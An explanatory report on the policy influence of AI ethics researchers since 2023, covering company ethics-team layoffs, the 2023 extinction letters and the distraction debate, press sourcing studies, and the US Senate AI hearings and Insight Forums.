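# How AI ethics researchers have gained and lost influence on AI policy since 2023

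## Who AI ethics researchers are and how policy influence can be judged

AI ethics researchers are scholars and policy analysts who study the social harms of AI systems and ask who should be held responsible for them. They work in universities, nonprofits and companies. Their subjects include discrimination by automated decisions, surveillance, the working conditions of people who label training data, and the power of a few technology companies. Much of this work concerns present harms, or harms caused by systems already in use. Most of it also treats AI as sociotechnical, meaning that how well a system works and whom it hurts depend on the people and institutions around it as well as on the software.

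By the start of 2023, AI ethics research had its own conferences, a few independent institutes and some experience advising governments. That year, public warnings that advanced AI could cause human extinction brought new people, new funding and company leaders into AI policy. Governments in the United States, Britain and the European Union have since written AI rules and, in several cases, weakened or withdrawn them. AI ethics researchers took part in many of these efforts, with very uneven results.

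### The field at the start of 2023

Studies of algorithmic bias first brought the field wide attention. In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, a test of commercial face-analysis software. One system's error rate was roughly 35 percentage points higher for Black women than for white men. The next year Gebru and other researchers signed a letter calling on Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to the police.

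The AI Now Institute grew out of a 2016 symposium that the Obama White House organised on AI and inequality, labour, ethics and health care. Its founders, Meredith Whittaker and Kate Crawford, launched it at New York University in November 2017. Crawford complained that people treated the arrival of AI in schools, hospitals and courts as a purely technical problem, and the institute aimed to bring in sociologists, lawyers and historians. In 2018 it proposed algorithmic impact assessments, modelled on environmental ones, in which a public agency would disclose the systems it used and let outside experts examine their effects. AI Now later became independent of the university and shifted its focus to the concentrated power of the technology industry. In 2021 and 2022, Whittaker and the institute's current directors, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, advised the chair of the Federal Trade Commission,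 the US consumer protection and competition agency.

The field's best-known paper is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models could be too big. These programs learn to predict text and now run chatbots. They had grown from 340 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, in BERT (2019) to 1.57 trillion in Switch-C (early 2021). Training at that scale takes a lot of energy, and the models seldom serve the people who suffer most from climate change. Residents of the Maldives, for example, face rising seas, but nobody was building comparable models for their language, Dhivehi. Text from the web over-represents younger people and rich countries, so collecting more of it does not guarantee diversity, and very large collections are too big to document. Bender, Gebru and colleagues also argued that the models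 produce fluent text without understanding it, and that readers supply a meaning that is not there.

Bender and colleagues recommended that developers weigh environmental and financial costs first, build datasets no larger than they can document, and look for research directions other than making models larger. Language models have changed enormously since then, and people still disagree about whether they understand anything, but the advice on energy and documentation does not depend on that question.

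Gebru's employment at Google, where she and Margaret Mitchell led the ethical AI team, ended after a dispute over the paper. In late 2020 managers asked her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, said Gebru and her co-authors had submitted it without waiting for internal review and had ignored recent research on reducing bias and energy use. Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and how, and wrote that if Google would not meet her conditions she would discuss a date for leaving. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. She says she did not resign and was fired. About 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 academics and other supporters signed a letter of protest, and nine members of Congress asked Google for an explanation. Google later dismissed Mitchell as well.

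In December 2021, exactly a year after leaving Google, Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to study AI's effects on marginalised groups independently of the large technology companies. It focused particularly on Africa and on African immigrants in the United States. One early project used satellite images to trace the legacy of apartheid in South African townships. Alex Hanna and Dylan Baker, two of Gebru's former colleagues, left Google to join DAIR.

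Where these people work affects what they can do in policy. Academic ethicists hold university posts in computer science, law, philosophy or sociology, and governments call on them as experts. Independent institutes such as AI Now, DAIR and Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute write directly for policymakers and the public. Rights groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union campaign and go to court, often using others' research. Ethics staff inside companies test products and draft internal rules, and they answer to company executives. "Civil society" covers the independent institutes and the rights groups, along with unions and consumer organisations. People move between these jobs or hold two at once. Crawford, for example, was at Microsoft Research when she co-founded AI Now.

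### Ethics staff inside companies

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 engineers, product managers and researchers in the United States between February and July 2023. All had recently done AI ethics work at one of eight technology companies. They were largely free to measure problems but had little power to fix them, since a fix, unlike a measurement, may require a product team to drop a feature or delay a launch. One ethics team got a fairness measure into its company's A/B testing platform, which compares versions of a product on live users, but a participant remarked that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". A scientist who joined a major launch three months before release recalled being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

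The law did move product teams, even legislation that had not yet passed. One participant said that if a single lawyer calls something a legal requirement, that overrides any amount of disagreement from executives. Staff also presented ethics as a matter of product quality, and they gained authority temporarily during public crises. Teams mostly postponed problems that fitted none of these descriptions, which is why Ahlawat and colleagues speak of "minimum viable ethics", after the bare-bones "minimum viable product" that software firms release first. Legal pressure could also narrow the work. One participant's team gave up projects on transparency and explanation when compliance became its main job. Ahlawat and colleagues recruited interviewees through LinkedIn, personal networks and referrals, so their study is better evidence of how these constraints operate than of how common they are.

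Several of the 26 lost their jobs before or after they spoke to the researchers. Twitter cut its ethical AI team in late 2022, days before Elon Musk's first mass layoffs, according to Fortune (2023). Microsoft's ethics and society team shrank from about 30 members in 2020 to seven after a reorganisation in October 2022, according to CMSWire, and Microsoft then eliminated it. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* broke that news in March 2023 and reported that three groups at the company were still working on AI's risks. Fortune (2023) also reported Microsoft's defence that its product teams now had their own people accountable for putting its AI principles into practice.

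Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns*, summarising a Financial Times report, says that dozens of ethics jobs were lost across Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Twitter, out of tens of thousands of technology layoffs. Google called the claims about its teams inaccurate. Dozens of jobs is a tiny number for the industry, but it is significant for a speciality in which a whole team might have seven members. Without a count of all ethics staff, though, the figures cannot show whether companies cut them at a higher rate than other employees.

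Ethics posts at AI companies have remained insecure. OpenAI hired Chloé Bakalar, previously Meta's chief ethicist, in August 2025, and she left within a year. She was the company's only dedicated ethicist and had not been replaced, The Free Press Journal reported in August 2026. OpenAI said that several teams share its ethics work, much as Microsoft had said three years earlier. Safety posts have been little more secure. Fortune (2026) listed OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, among that summer's departures. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks from its models, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). At Google, a responsibility team of roughly 90 people was about to move from the DeepMind research division to global affairs, closer to the company's lobbyists. DIGITIMES's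 *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) described worries inside the company that the team would lose independence.

### How the field differs from AI safety research

AI safety researchers work on preventing severe accidents, misuse or loss of control involving advanced AI. Many of them worry about existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field to philosophical writing on superintelligence and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. It traces AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. When a system does harm, a safety researcher tends to look for an objective that its designers specified badly, while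 an ethics researcher is more likely to ask who chose the objective and whose interests it serves.

The subjects of AI safety and AI ethics nevertheless overlap. Safety researchers try to interpret what goes on inside a model, and ethics researchers want automated decisions to be understandable to the people they affect. Opaque systems make both goals difficult. Both groups also want humans to be able to supervise complex systems and be accountable for them.

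Roytburg and Miller studied how far AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together by sorting 6,442 papers from twelve computer science conferences between 2020 and 2025 by their keywords. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one camp. Yet 51% of authors with at least two papers count as mixed, because their papers contain keywords from both lists. The separate rates for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) produce 83.1% overall if the count leaves out every tie to a mixed author, so that figure describes the more specialised half of the network. Authors also qualify as mixed easily under the keyword test, and conference papers leave out most of what lawyers, sociologists and policy institutes write.

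*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an essay written after the first of that year's open letters on AI risk, argues in more detail against dividing people into two camps. It says the main real disagreement is over how likely AI systems are to escape human control. People who agree on that question can still disagree about whether current progress is exaggerated, or whether talk of extinction helps AI companies. Many people therefore belong to both fields or to neither. The fields' names are also misleading, since some prominent moral philosophers work on the far future, and a biased system is a safety problem for the person it harms. The labels are still useful for describing what someone works on, as long as readers don't infer a whole set of beliefs from them. Since 2023, researchers in the two fields have also argued over whether warnings of extinction distract from present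 harms, and over who gets funding.

### Access, adoption and durability

Claims about policy influence often conflate access, adoption and durability, which need separate evidence. Access means that policymakers invited, consulted or appointed someone, or that the press or officials quoted them. Adoption means that a proposal entered a law, rule, standard or official programme. Durability means that the proposal stays in force and officials apply it.

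Suppose a sociologist testifies to a state legislature about software that ranks job applicants. She asks for a yearly bias audit by an outside firm, with published results, and the legislature writes the requirement into law. Eighteen months later, a new majority repeals it before the first audit is due. She had access and her proposal was adopted, so a newspaper profile written the week the bill passed would have called her influential. But the proposal lacked durability and led to no audits.

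Even then, crediting her with the clause might have been a mistake. A union may have asked for the same audit. The bill's sponsor may have drafted the clause before the hearing and invited her because she already agreed with it. An auditing firm may have lobbied for it to get the business. In any of these cases, the law would match her wishes but would have passed without her. Better evidence would be a draft from before her testimony that lacks the clause and a later one that has her wording, or an account of the change from a legislative aide with no reason to flatter her. The case for her influence would be stronger still if nobody else had asked for the clause and a powerful lobby had opposed it, but evidence this good is rare.

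Looking only at the text of laws can also miss influence. Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems policymakers take up, is harder to trace than a clause in a law. The sociologist's audit might be gone while hiring software remains a regular subject of hearings because of her. A repeal may also reflect an election more than any judgement of the policy.

Judging industry's influence takes the same care. Regulatory capture happens when a regulated industry steers policy towards its own interests and away from the public's. Companies can do this by lobbying, hiring former officials, or knowing more than the regulator about how their products work. But a rule that companies like may also serve the public, or may reflect what officials believed before companies lobbied them. A charge of capture therefore needs evidence that the industry steered the policy and that the public was worse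 off as a result.

Companies can also shape a rule after its adoption. Ahlawat and colleagues expect AI policy to follow the pattern that the legal scholar Ari Waldman describes in privacy law. The EU's data protection regulation lets a company process personal data for its "legitimate interests", among other grounds, but barely defines the term, so company lawyers and compliance staff are the first to interpret it. Regulators and judges may then accept the existence of a review procedure as evidence of compliance, whatever the procedure achieves, and the companies' interpretation of the rule can stand for years.

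## The 2023 extinction warnings and the fight for press attention

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check that companies followed them.

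The letter is best known for its questions about "nonhuman minds" and the loss of control of civilisation, but it also mentions propaganda and the automation of fulfilling jobs. It calls for new regulators, audits, liability for harm, and watermarks to tell synthetic media from real, all of which could have appeared in an AI ethics report. Its first note cites both *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a standard text on how AI might escape human control.

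More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by the time Fortune (2023) reported on it, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI. It eventually had 31,810 signatures. Some early signatures were fake, including those of Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and the institute then began verifying new signatories. The Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

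Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, replied within days. They agreed with several of the recommendations and noted that they had made some of them first, but wrote that these were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes the harms of AI to the people and corporations that deploy it, and recommends that regulators focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mitchell also objected, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4".

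In early May Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computing's Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Google to warn about the dangers of AI. Reporters and officials sought him out. When CNN asked him about earlier whistleblowers such as Gebru, he said her concerns were less "existential" than his. Gebru, the UCLA scholar Safiya Noble and other women and non-binary technology experts responded in Coding Rights' *Open letter to News Media and Policy Makers*. They wrote that the risk is already existential for a refugee who loses the right to asylum because of racism in border systems, and asked journalists and policymakers to consult a wider range of experts. Meredith Whittaker, by then president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, told Fast Company that Hinton had not supported Gebru and Mitchell when they took risks much earlier in their careers.

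The second warning, on 30 May, was a single sentence of 22 words. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike the March letter, it proposed no policy, which made it easier to sign. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 other researchers, executives and professionals. A few signatories bridged the division between safety and ethics, including Marian Rogers Croak, who ran Google's centre for responsible AI, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has written about how smaller harms might accumulate into a catastrophe. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed, and said it was crucial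 to address the harms people already suffer.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, that the greatest risks of a technology have historically come from the people who control it. Bender wrote in a tweet, which the Columbia Journalism Review reprinted, that when "the AI bros scream 'Look a monster!'" to distract people from data theft and biased systems, the public should copy Scooby-Doo and unmask them.

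### The claim that extinction talk is a distraction

In the most quoted version of the argument, Whittaker told The Atlantic that "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story is being used to hijack attention" from the problem that regulation needs to solve. In a June 2023 editorial, *Nature* urged readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. In October, Buolamwini said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

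Extinction warnings could plausibly draw attention away from AI ethics, because a committee has a limited number of hearings, reporters copy one another's choice of subject, and a foundation that funds one programme may have to refuse another. But Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, points out that the total attention given to AI need not stay fixed. The warnings might persuade people that AI in general needs attention, some of which might then go to bias or surveillance. Whether AI ethics gains or loses depends on which effect is larger. Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, also observes that calls for the other field to be quiet come overwhelmingly from ethics researchers.

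Some critics go further and allege that companies chose the distraction deliberately. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), who heads journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, compares AI executives with the cigarette manufacturers who met in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by demanding more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives are cleverer because they advertise enormous future dangers, which makes present harms look small and the companies look like the only ones able to manage the technology. Kayser-Bril also notes that none of the executives who called for a pause in March 2023 then paused. That September, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of the extinction statement in a speech and moments later praised the voluntary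 rules that US companies had drawn up.

The speech is good evidence of agenda-setting, since a sentence written by a small nonprofit had reached the head of the Commission within four months, but it is little evidence of motive. Kayser-Bril doubts that there was a secret meeting and thinks executives probably just saw that the story worked. A wish to avoid regulation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Hinton and Bengio had no AI company to protect, and Meta, which had plenty to lose from rules on present harms, sided with the critics instead of warning about extinction. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, warned in November 2023 against letting speculative predictions crowd out "proximate challenges".

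*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) criticizes the distraction argument step by step. One version holds that warnings of extinction increase hype and investment, which distract people from current harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation for the hype, that ChatGPT drew the investment and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. Even if the warnings did attract money, the argument would still need evidence that the extra money reduced work on current harms.

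The disagreement is also moral. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. People who think AI has a real chance of killing everyone will not regard talking about it as a distraction, whatever the effect on press coverage of bias, while those who think the chance is negligible will resent even a small loss of that coverage.

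### What extinction headlines do to readers

The most careful test concerns ordinary readers. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each treatment group saw five headlines with short introductions, all about either catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. A control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not drive the results.

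Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table compares people who read the existential-risk headlines with the control group. The P values in brackets are adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 (<0.01) | not comparable | +0.25 (0.01) |
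| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 (<0.01) | not comparable | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

As expected, the headlines raised people's ratings of catastrophic risk, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The only result resembling distraction came from Study 2, where readers of the catastrophic headlines thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. Study 3, which was larger, did not reproduce the drop. Its 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small distracting effect remains possible but a large one looks unlikely. In every group of Study 3, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

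An earlier experiment by Friedrich (2023), which Häggström cites, even found that people who had first read about safety concerns gave more support to work on ethics problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay sympathetic to AI safety, treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as refuting the distraction claim. Hoes was more cautious, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

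Her caution is right, partly because participants could rate both catastrophe and bias nine out of ten, while a senator with time for one hearing or an editor with one front page has to choose between them. Participants also read a handful of headlines once, whereas officials in 2023 spent months hearing from famous scientists and chief executives. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the study in the same way, as evidence against distraction in individual minds that leaves open the question of distraction in agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention.

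### Attention, money and policy after the letters

Häggström also points to a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who examined five kinds of evidence for signs that ethics researchers had lost ground after that spring. On policy, Grunewald found that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as advanced models, and that members of Congress kept introducing bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. The Senate's closed forums included one session on doomsday scenarios and others on current concerns.

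Grunewald used a simple statistical model of Google searches to try to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of general interest in AI. Most effects on searches for AI ethics subjects, people and organisations were too small to distinguish from zero. Searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of interest in existential risk, while searches for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League rose by the same amount. The model works only if nothing unmeasured affected both kinds of search, which is hard to believe when AI was constantly in the news that year.

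Whittaker, Bender and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, gained Twitter followers faster during and after the wave of extinction coverage than before it. Ethics organisations also continued to raise money. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years and DAIR $1.1 million over two. Grunewald's last comparison is with environmentalism, where fear of climate catastrophe does not seem to have stopped rich countries from dealing with air pollution, though an analogy like this is weak evidence.

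This is decent evidence against the prediction that AI ethics would collapse, but the field may still have done worse than it otherwise would have. After ChatGPT, attention to almost everything about AI increased, so ethics researchers could gain followers, grants and bills while their share of the discussion shrank. The analysis also ends in late 2023, when foundations had barely had time to change what they funded, and Grunewald works in AI governance, closer to the safety side. Testing Buolamwini's version of the claim would require other evidence, such as a count of hearings by subject before and after May 2023, or staff accounts of bills on present harms that a committee dropped to make room.

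### Who gets quoted

AI ethics researchers received little press coverage even before the 2023 extinction warnings. According to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, 33% of the sources in British AI coverage in 2018 came from industry, almost twice the academic share, and nearly 60% of articles concerned an industry product, initiative or announcement. *Ever heard of ethical AI?* (2022) reports that in studies of both Britain and Germany, only 4% of AI articles cited anyone from civil society. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) summarises a study of thirty years of American and British news, in which the ten most cited AI experts took up 70% of the space and women were 6% of the sample. The signatories of the Coding Rights letter were right that sourcing was narrow, but the problem began long before Hinton left Google.

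Two later counts disagree about how far industry dominates press coverage. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) examined the New York Times from January to March 2024. Of the people the newspaper quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry, and only 3.5% of the people it mentioned came from civil society. Barakat also noticed that reporters called company staff "AI experts" and a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". Barakat gives no sample size, so the percentages could be based on a few dozen people or several hundred.

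In *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues examined 905 articles published in ten German newspapers and magazines between November 2022 and April 2024. They identified 1,247 speakers who had commented on language models. Of these, 30.1% came from business, 29.8% came from science, and 11.9% were politicians. Among the speakers who qualified as experts, 41% built AI systems, while about 25% assessed their ethical and social consequences and 20% studied how they work.

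Because these German figures are monthly, they also help show whether talk of extinction drove ethics out of the newspapers. Builders were the largest group of experts in most months, but people offering ethical assessments overtook them from July to September 2023, just after the extinction statement, when any such effect should have appeared. Lüders and colleagues know of no event that explains the rise, and they define ethical expertise loosely enough to include the novelist John Grisham. Only about half of the people in the category were scientists. So the German press gave space to ethical questions in 2023, but much of it went to people who do not research them.

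### The dispute over capabilities and credibility

The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge instead blames ethics researchers themselves for any loss of influence. It argues that "stochastic parrot" began as a useful description of real flaws but became a way to end arguments, which people used to dismiss each new model before its release. GPT-4 then did things they had ruled out. According to the newsletter, critics had tied valid complaints about data and accountability to the claim that the products were no good, so anyone impressed by the products could reject those complaints too.

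Some prominent critics underestimated how capable AI would become. Whittaker told The Atlantic in June 2023 that GPT-4 was only an incremental improvement: "It's just more data and parameters". Three and a half years later, AI agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI writes most of the code at the leading labs and does a growing share of their research. It has also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A policymaker who had relied on the "stochastic parrot" slogan to predict how useful these systems would be would have been badly wrong, whether or not the systems understand anything.

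Nobody has shown that the researchers lost influence because of these mistakes. The Algorithmic Bridge reports its author's impression that ethicists had gone quiet, but raises the possibility that they had only left Twitter. Grunewald's follower counts and the German newspapers suggest the opposite for 2023. The available studies count press quotes and followers, so they don't show whether legislative staff stopped calling people who had been wrong about GPT-4.

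The researchers' best answer is that most of the harms they study do not depend on weak models. In face recognition, Gender Shades exposed systems that made far more mistakes with Black women. Better software can reduce those mistakes, but it also makes it easier for police to follow everyone at a demonstration. A stronger hiring model may learn an employer's past preferences more accurately, including the illegal ones. A more capable chatbot does not mean better pay for the people who label its training data, and it may threaten more jobs than a poor one.

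This answer does not defend every argument in the field. The objection that an AI tutor or legal assistant gets things wrong weakens as the error rate falls, and critics need to recheck it with each new model. Researchers who keep such objections separate from their case on surveillance or labour can admit a mistaken forecast about capabilities without giving up that case.

### Books, essays and a change of message

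After 2023 several critics wrote books for general readers. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor separate generative AI, such as chatbots, from predictive AI, which is supposed to forecast who will commit a crime or do well in a job. They apply the "snake oil" label mostly to predictive AI, because people's lives are hard to forecast and more computing power may not change that. Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's research director, are more critical in *The AI Con* (2025). They treat "AI" as largely a marketing term and call chatbots machines for extruding synthetic text. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao combines a history of OpenAI with reporting on data workers in Kenya and communities near data centres in Chile, and compares AI companies to colonial empires.

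*Empire of AI* became a New York Times bestseller, which shows that a book about labour and land could find a large audience during an AI boom. A bestseller can also bring access, through interviews and invitations, but its sales are not by themselves evidence of influence on laws.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, addressed policy debates more directly. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to have large effects, but think these will take decades because hospitals, firms and governments reorganise slowly even when an invention works. They recommend making society more resilient to accidents and misuse, and they oppose trying to prevent an AI takeover by concentrating control of AI in a few hands. The New Yorker soon paired the essay with *AI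 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years, as rival views of the future. That gave two sceptics of extinction warnings as much prominence as the people issuing them, which Whittaker and Bender had rarely had in 2023.

"AI as Normal Technology" has held up better than the claim that models were barely improving, because it distinguishes what AI can do from how fast institutions adopt it. But more than a billion people now use AI, and the labs have reorganised their own work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that using a chatbot is a much smaller change than reorganising a hospital around one, but their decades-long timetable for adoption looks less plausible than it did in 2025.

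Meanwhile some campaigners who had emphasised extinction in 2023 took up subjects from AI ethics, such as power and jobs. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot picture themselves in the story. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. The Future of Life Institute had already joined the youth group Encode Justice in October 2023 in a letter on "both present harms and emerging threats". Its Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 warns of power concentrating in "unaccountable institutions", language similar to AI Now's. The institute may have borrowed this theme from ethics researchers or learned from polls like Trippenbach's that it works.

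AlgorithmWatch set out its approach in September 2025. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that highly capable models already need urgent governance and that long-term risks are real. They object to treating superintelligence as inevitable, because people then make every other decision as if the choice of which systems to build were already settled. They also reject the arithmetic of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions today. When a 1% chance of extinction is multiplied by all the people who might ever live, the result outweighs any violation of rights today. The 1% in such calculations comes from polling experts about something that has never happened.

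The objection is fair against longtermism, but it doesn't apply to many people who worry about extinction. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting future people. Someone who believes that estimate can call the risk urgent without being a longtermist. The dispute is then over whether 1% is a reasonable estimate, and Loi and colleagues have a stronger argument when they say a poll can't settle that.

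Loi and colleagues advise engaging with long-term risk while broadening its definition. They argue that rights violations can weaken democracies, that weak democracies cooperate badly, and that countries that cannot cooperate will struggle to contain any global threat. They consider this path to catastrophe about as plausible as one caused by misaligned AI and complain that longtermists neglect it, though they admit that this suspected bias needs empirical study. They are willing to borrow forecasting and other quantitative methods from longtermists. AlgorithmWatch uses these methods to assess how particular systems affect fundamental rights, and also does field research. In tests around regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland, it found that chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation often failed to recognise regional candidates.

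## The US Senate's AI hearings and closed forums, 2023 to 2024

In May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held the first of six public hearings on the "Oversight of AI". Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, thought ordinary committee hearings were not enough, so that autumn he and three colleagues also held nine private meetings, the AI Insight Forums. AI ethics researchers had access to both, but very little of what they asked for became federal law.

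### The "Oversight of AI" hearings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed all six hearings, about 15 hours of testimony, to find beliefs about AI that company witnesses put forward and senators accepted. Leach listed the witnesses and the interests they represented, and grouped short passages of testimony into themes.

Leach reports three such beliefs, which are that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must stay ahead of China. On benefits, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the first hearing that AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems could not. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses without that qualification. On inevitability, Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, said that the AI genie was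 "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. Blumenthal said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen". On rivalry, the head of a deepfake-detection company warned against copying China's approach to regulation, and Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would spread the Communist Party's values.

Leach presents these as industry ideas that senators took up, but the order of the hearings does not always fit that account. Booker mentioned the genie at the first hearing, and Dally did not testify until the third. Coons also spoke at the first hearing, before either of the company witnesses whom Leach quotes on foreign competition testified. The senators may have heard these ideas from companies elsewhere or may already have held them. Some people outside industry also believed in AI's benefits. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist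 who had signed the pause letter, put the potential value of general-purpose AI at $14 quadrillion.

The study is openly critical of the technology industry. It illustrates each belief with quotations but does not count how often witnesses or senators expressed or disputed it. Leach also argues that AI will never live up to its makers' promises. That prediction has held up less well than the study's other criticism, that the hearings hardly considered who would benefit.

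The abstract says that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". Elsewhere the paper gives the total as 21 witnesses but describes industry representatives as "ten of sixteen participants". A recount from its own witness list produces neither ten nor sixteen:

| Leach's category | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Industry combined with academia or AI ethics research | 3 |
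| Formerly in the technology industry | 2 |
| Academia only | 3 |
| News and broadcasting | 3 |
| State government | 1 |
| Academia, formerly civil society | 1 |

Industry's share is therefore 38% if only the first row counts, 52% if mixed affiliations are included, and 62% if former employees are also included. The mixed group includes Yoshua Bengio, who is much better known as an academic who warns about AI than as a businessman. "Overwhelmingly" is too strong for any of these figures, though industry was by far the largest group. Leach labels only one witness an AI ethics researcher, Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google. She testified at the last of the six hearings, sixteen months after Altman appeared at the first.

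The senators in charge were also willing to go against companies' wishes. During the same period, Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, sponsored a bill to deny AI companies the legal immunity that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

### Who came to the Insight Forums

The first forum, on 13 September 2023, drew more than 65 senators to hear Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Altman and others. The organisers kept the press out and did not let senators ask questions. Senator Elizabeth Warren called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent". About 60% of the guests were public figures from prominent technology companies, according to Gabby Miller's *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023) for the website Tech Policy Press.

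The later forums drew a more mixed group. After six forums, Miller counted 108 attendees, of whom 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from academia. The civil society count includes the conservative Heritage Foundation as well as civil rights groups and unions. After the seventh forum, 13 of the 127 attendees had come from unions.

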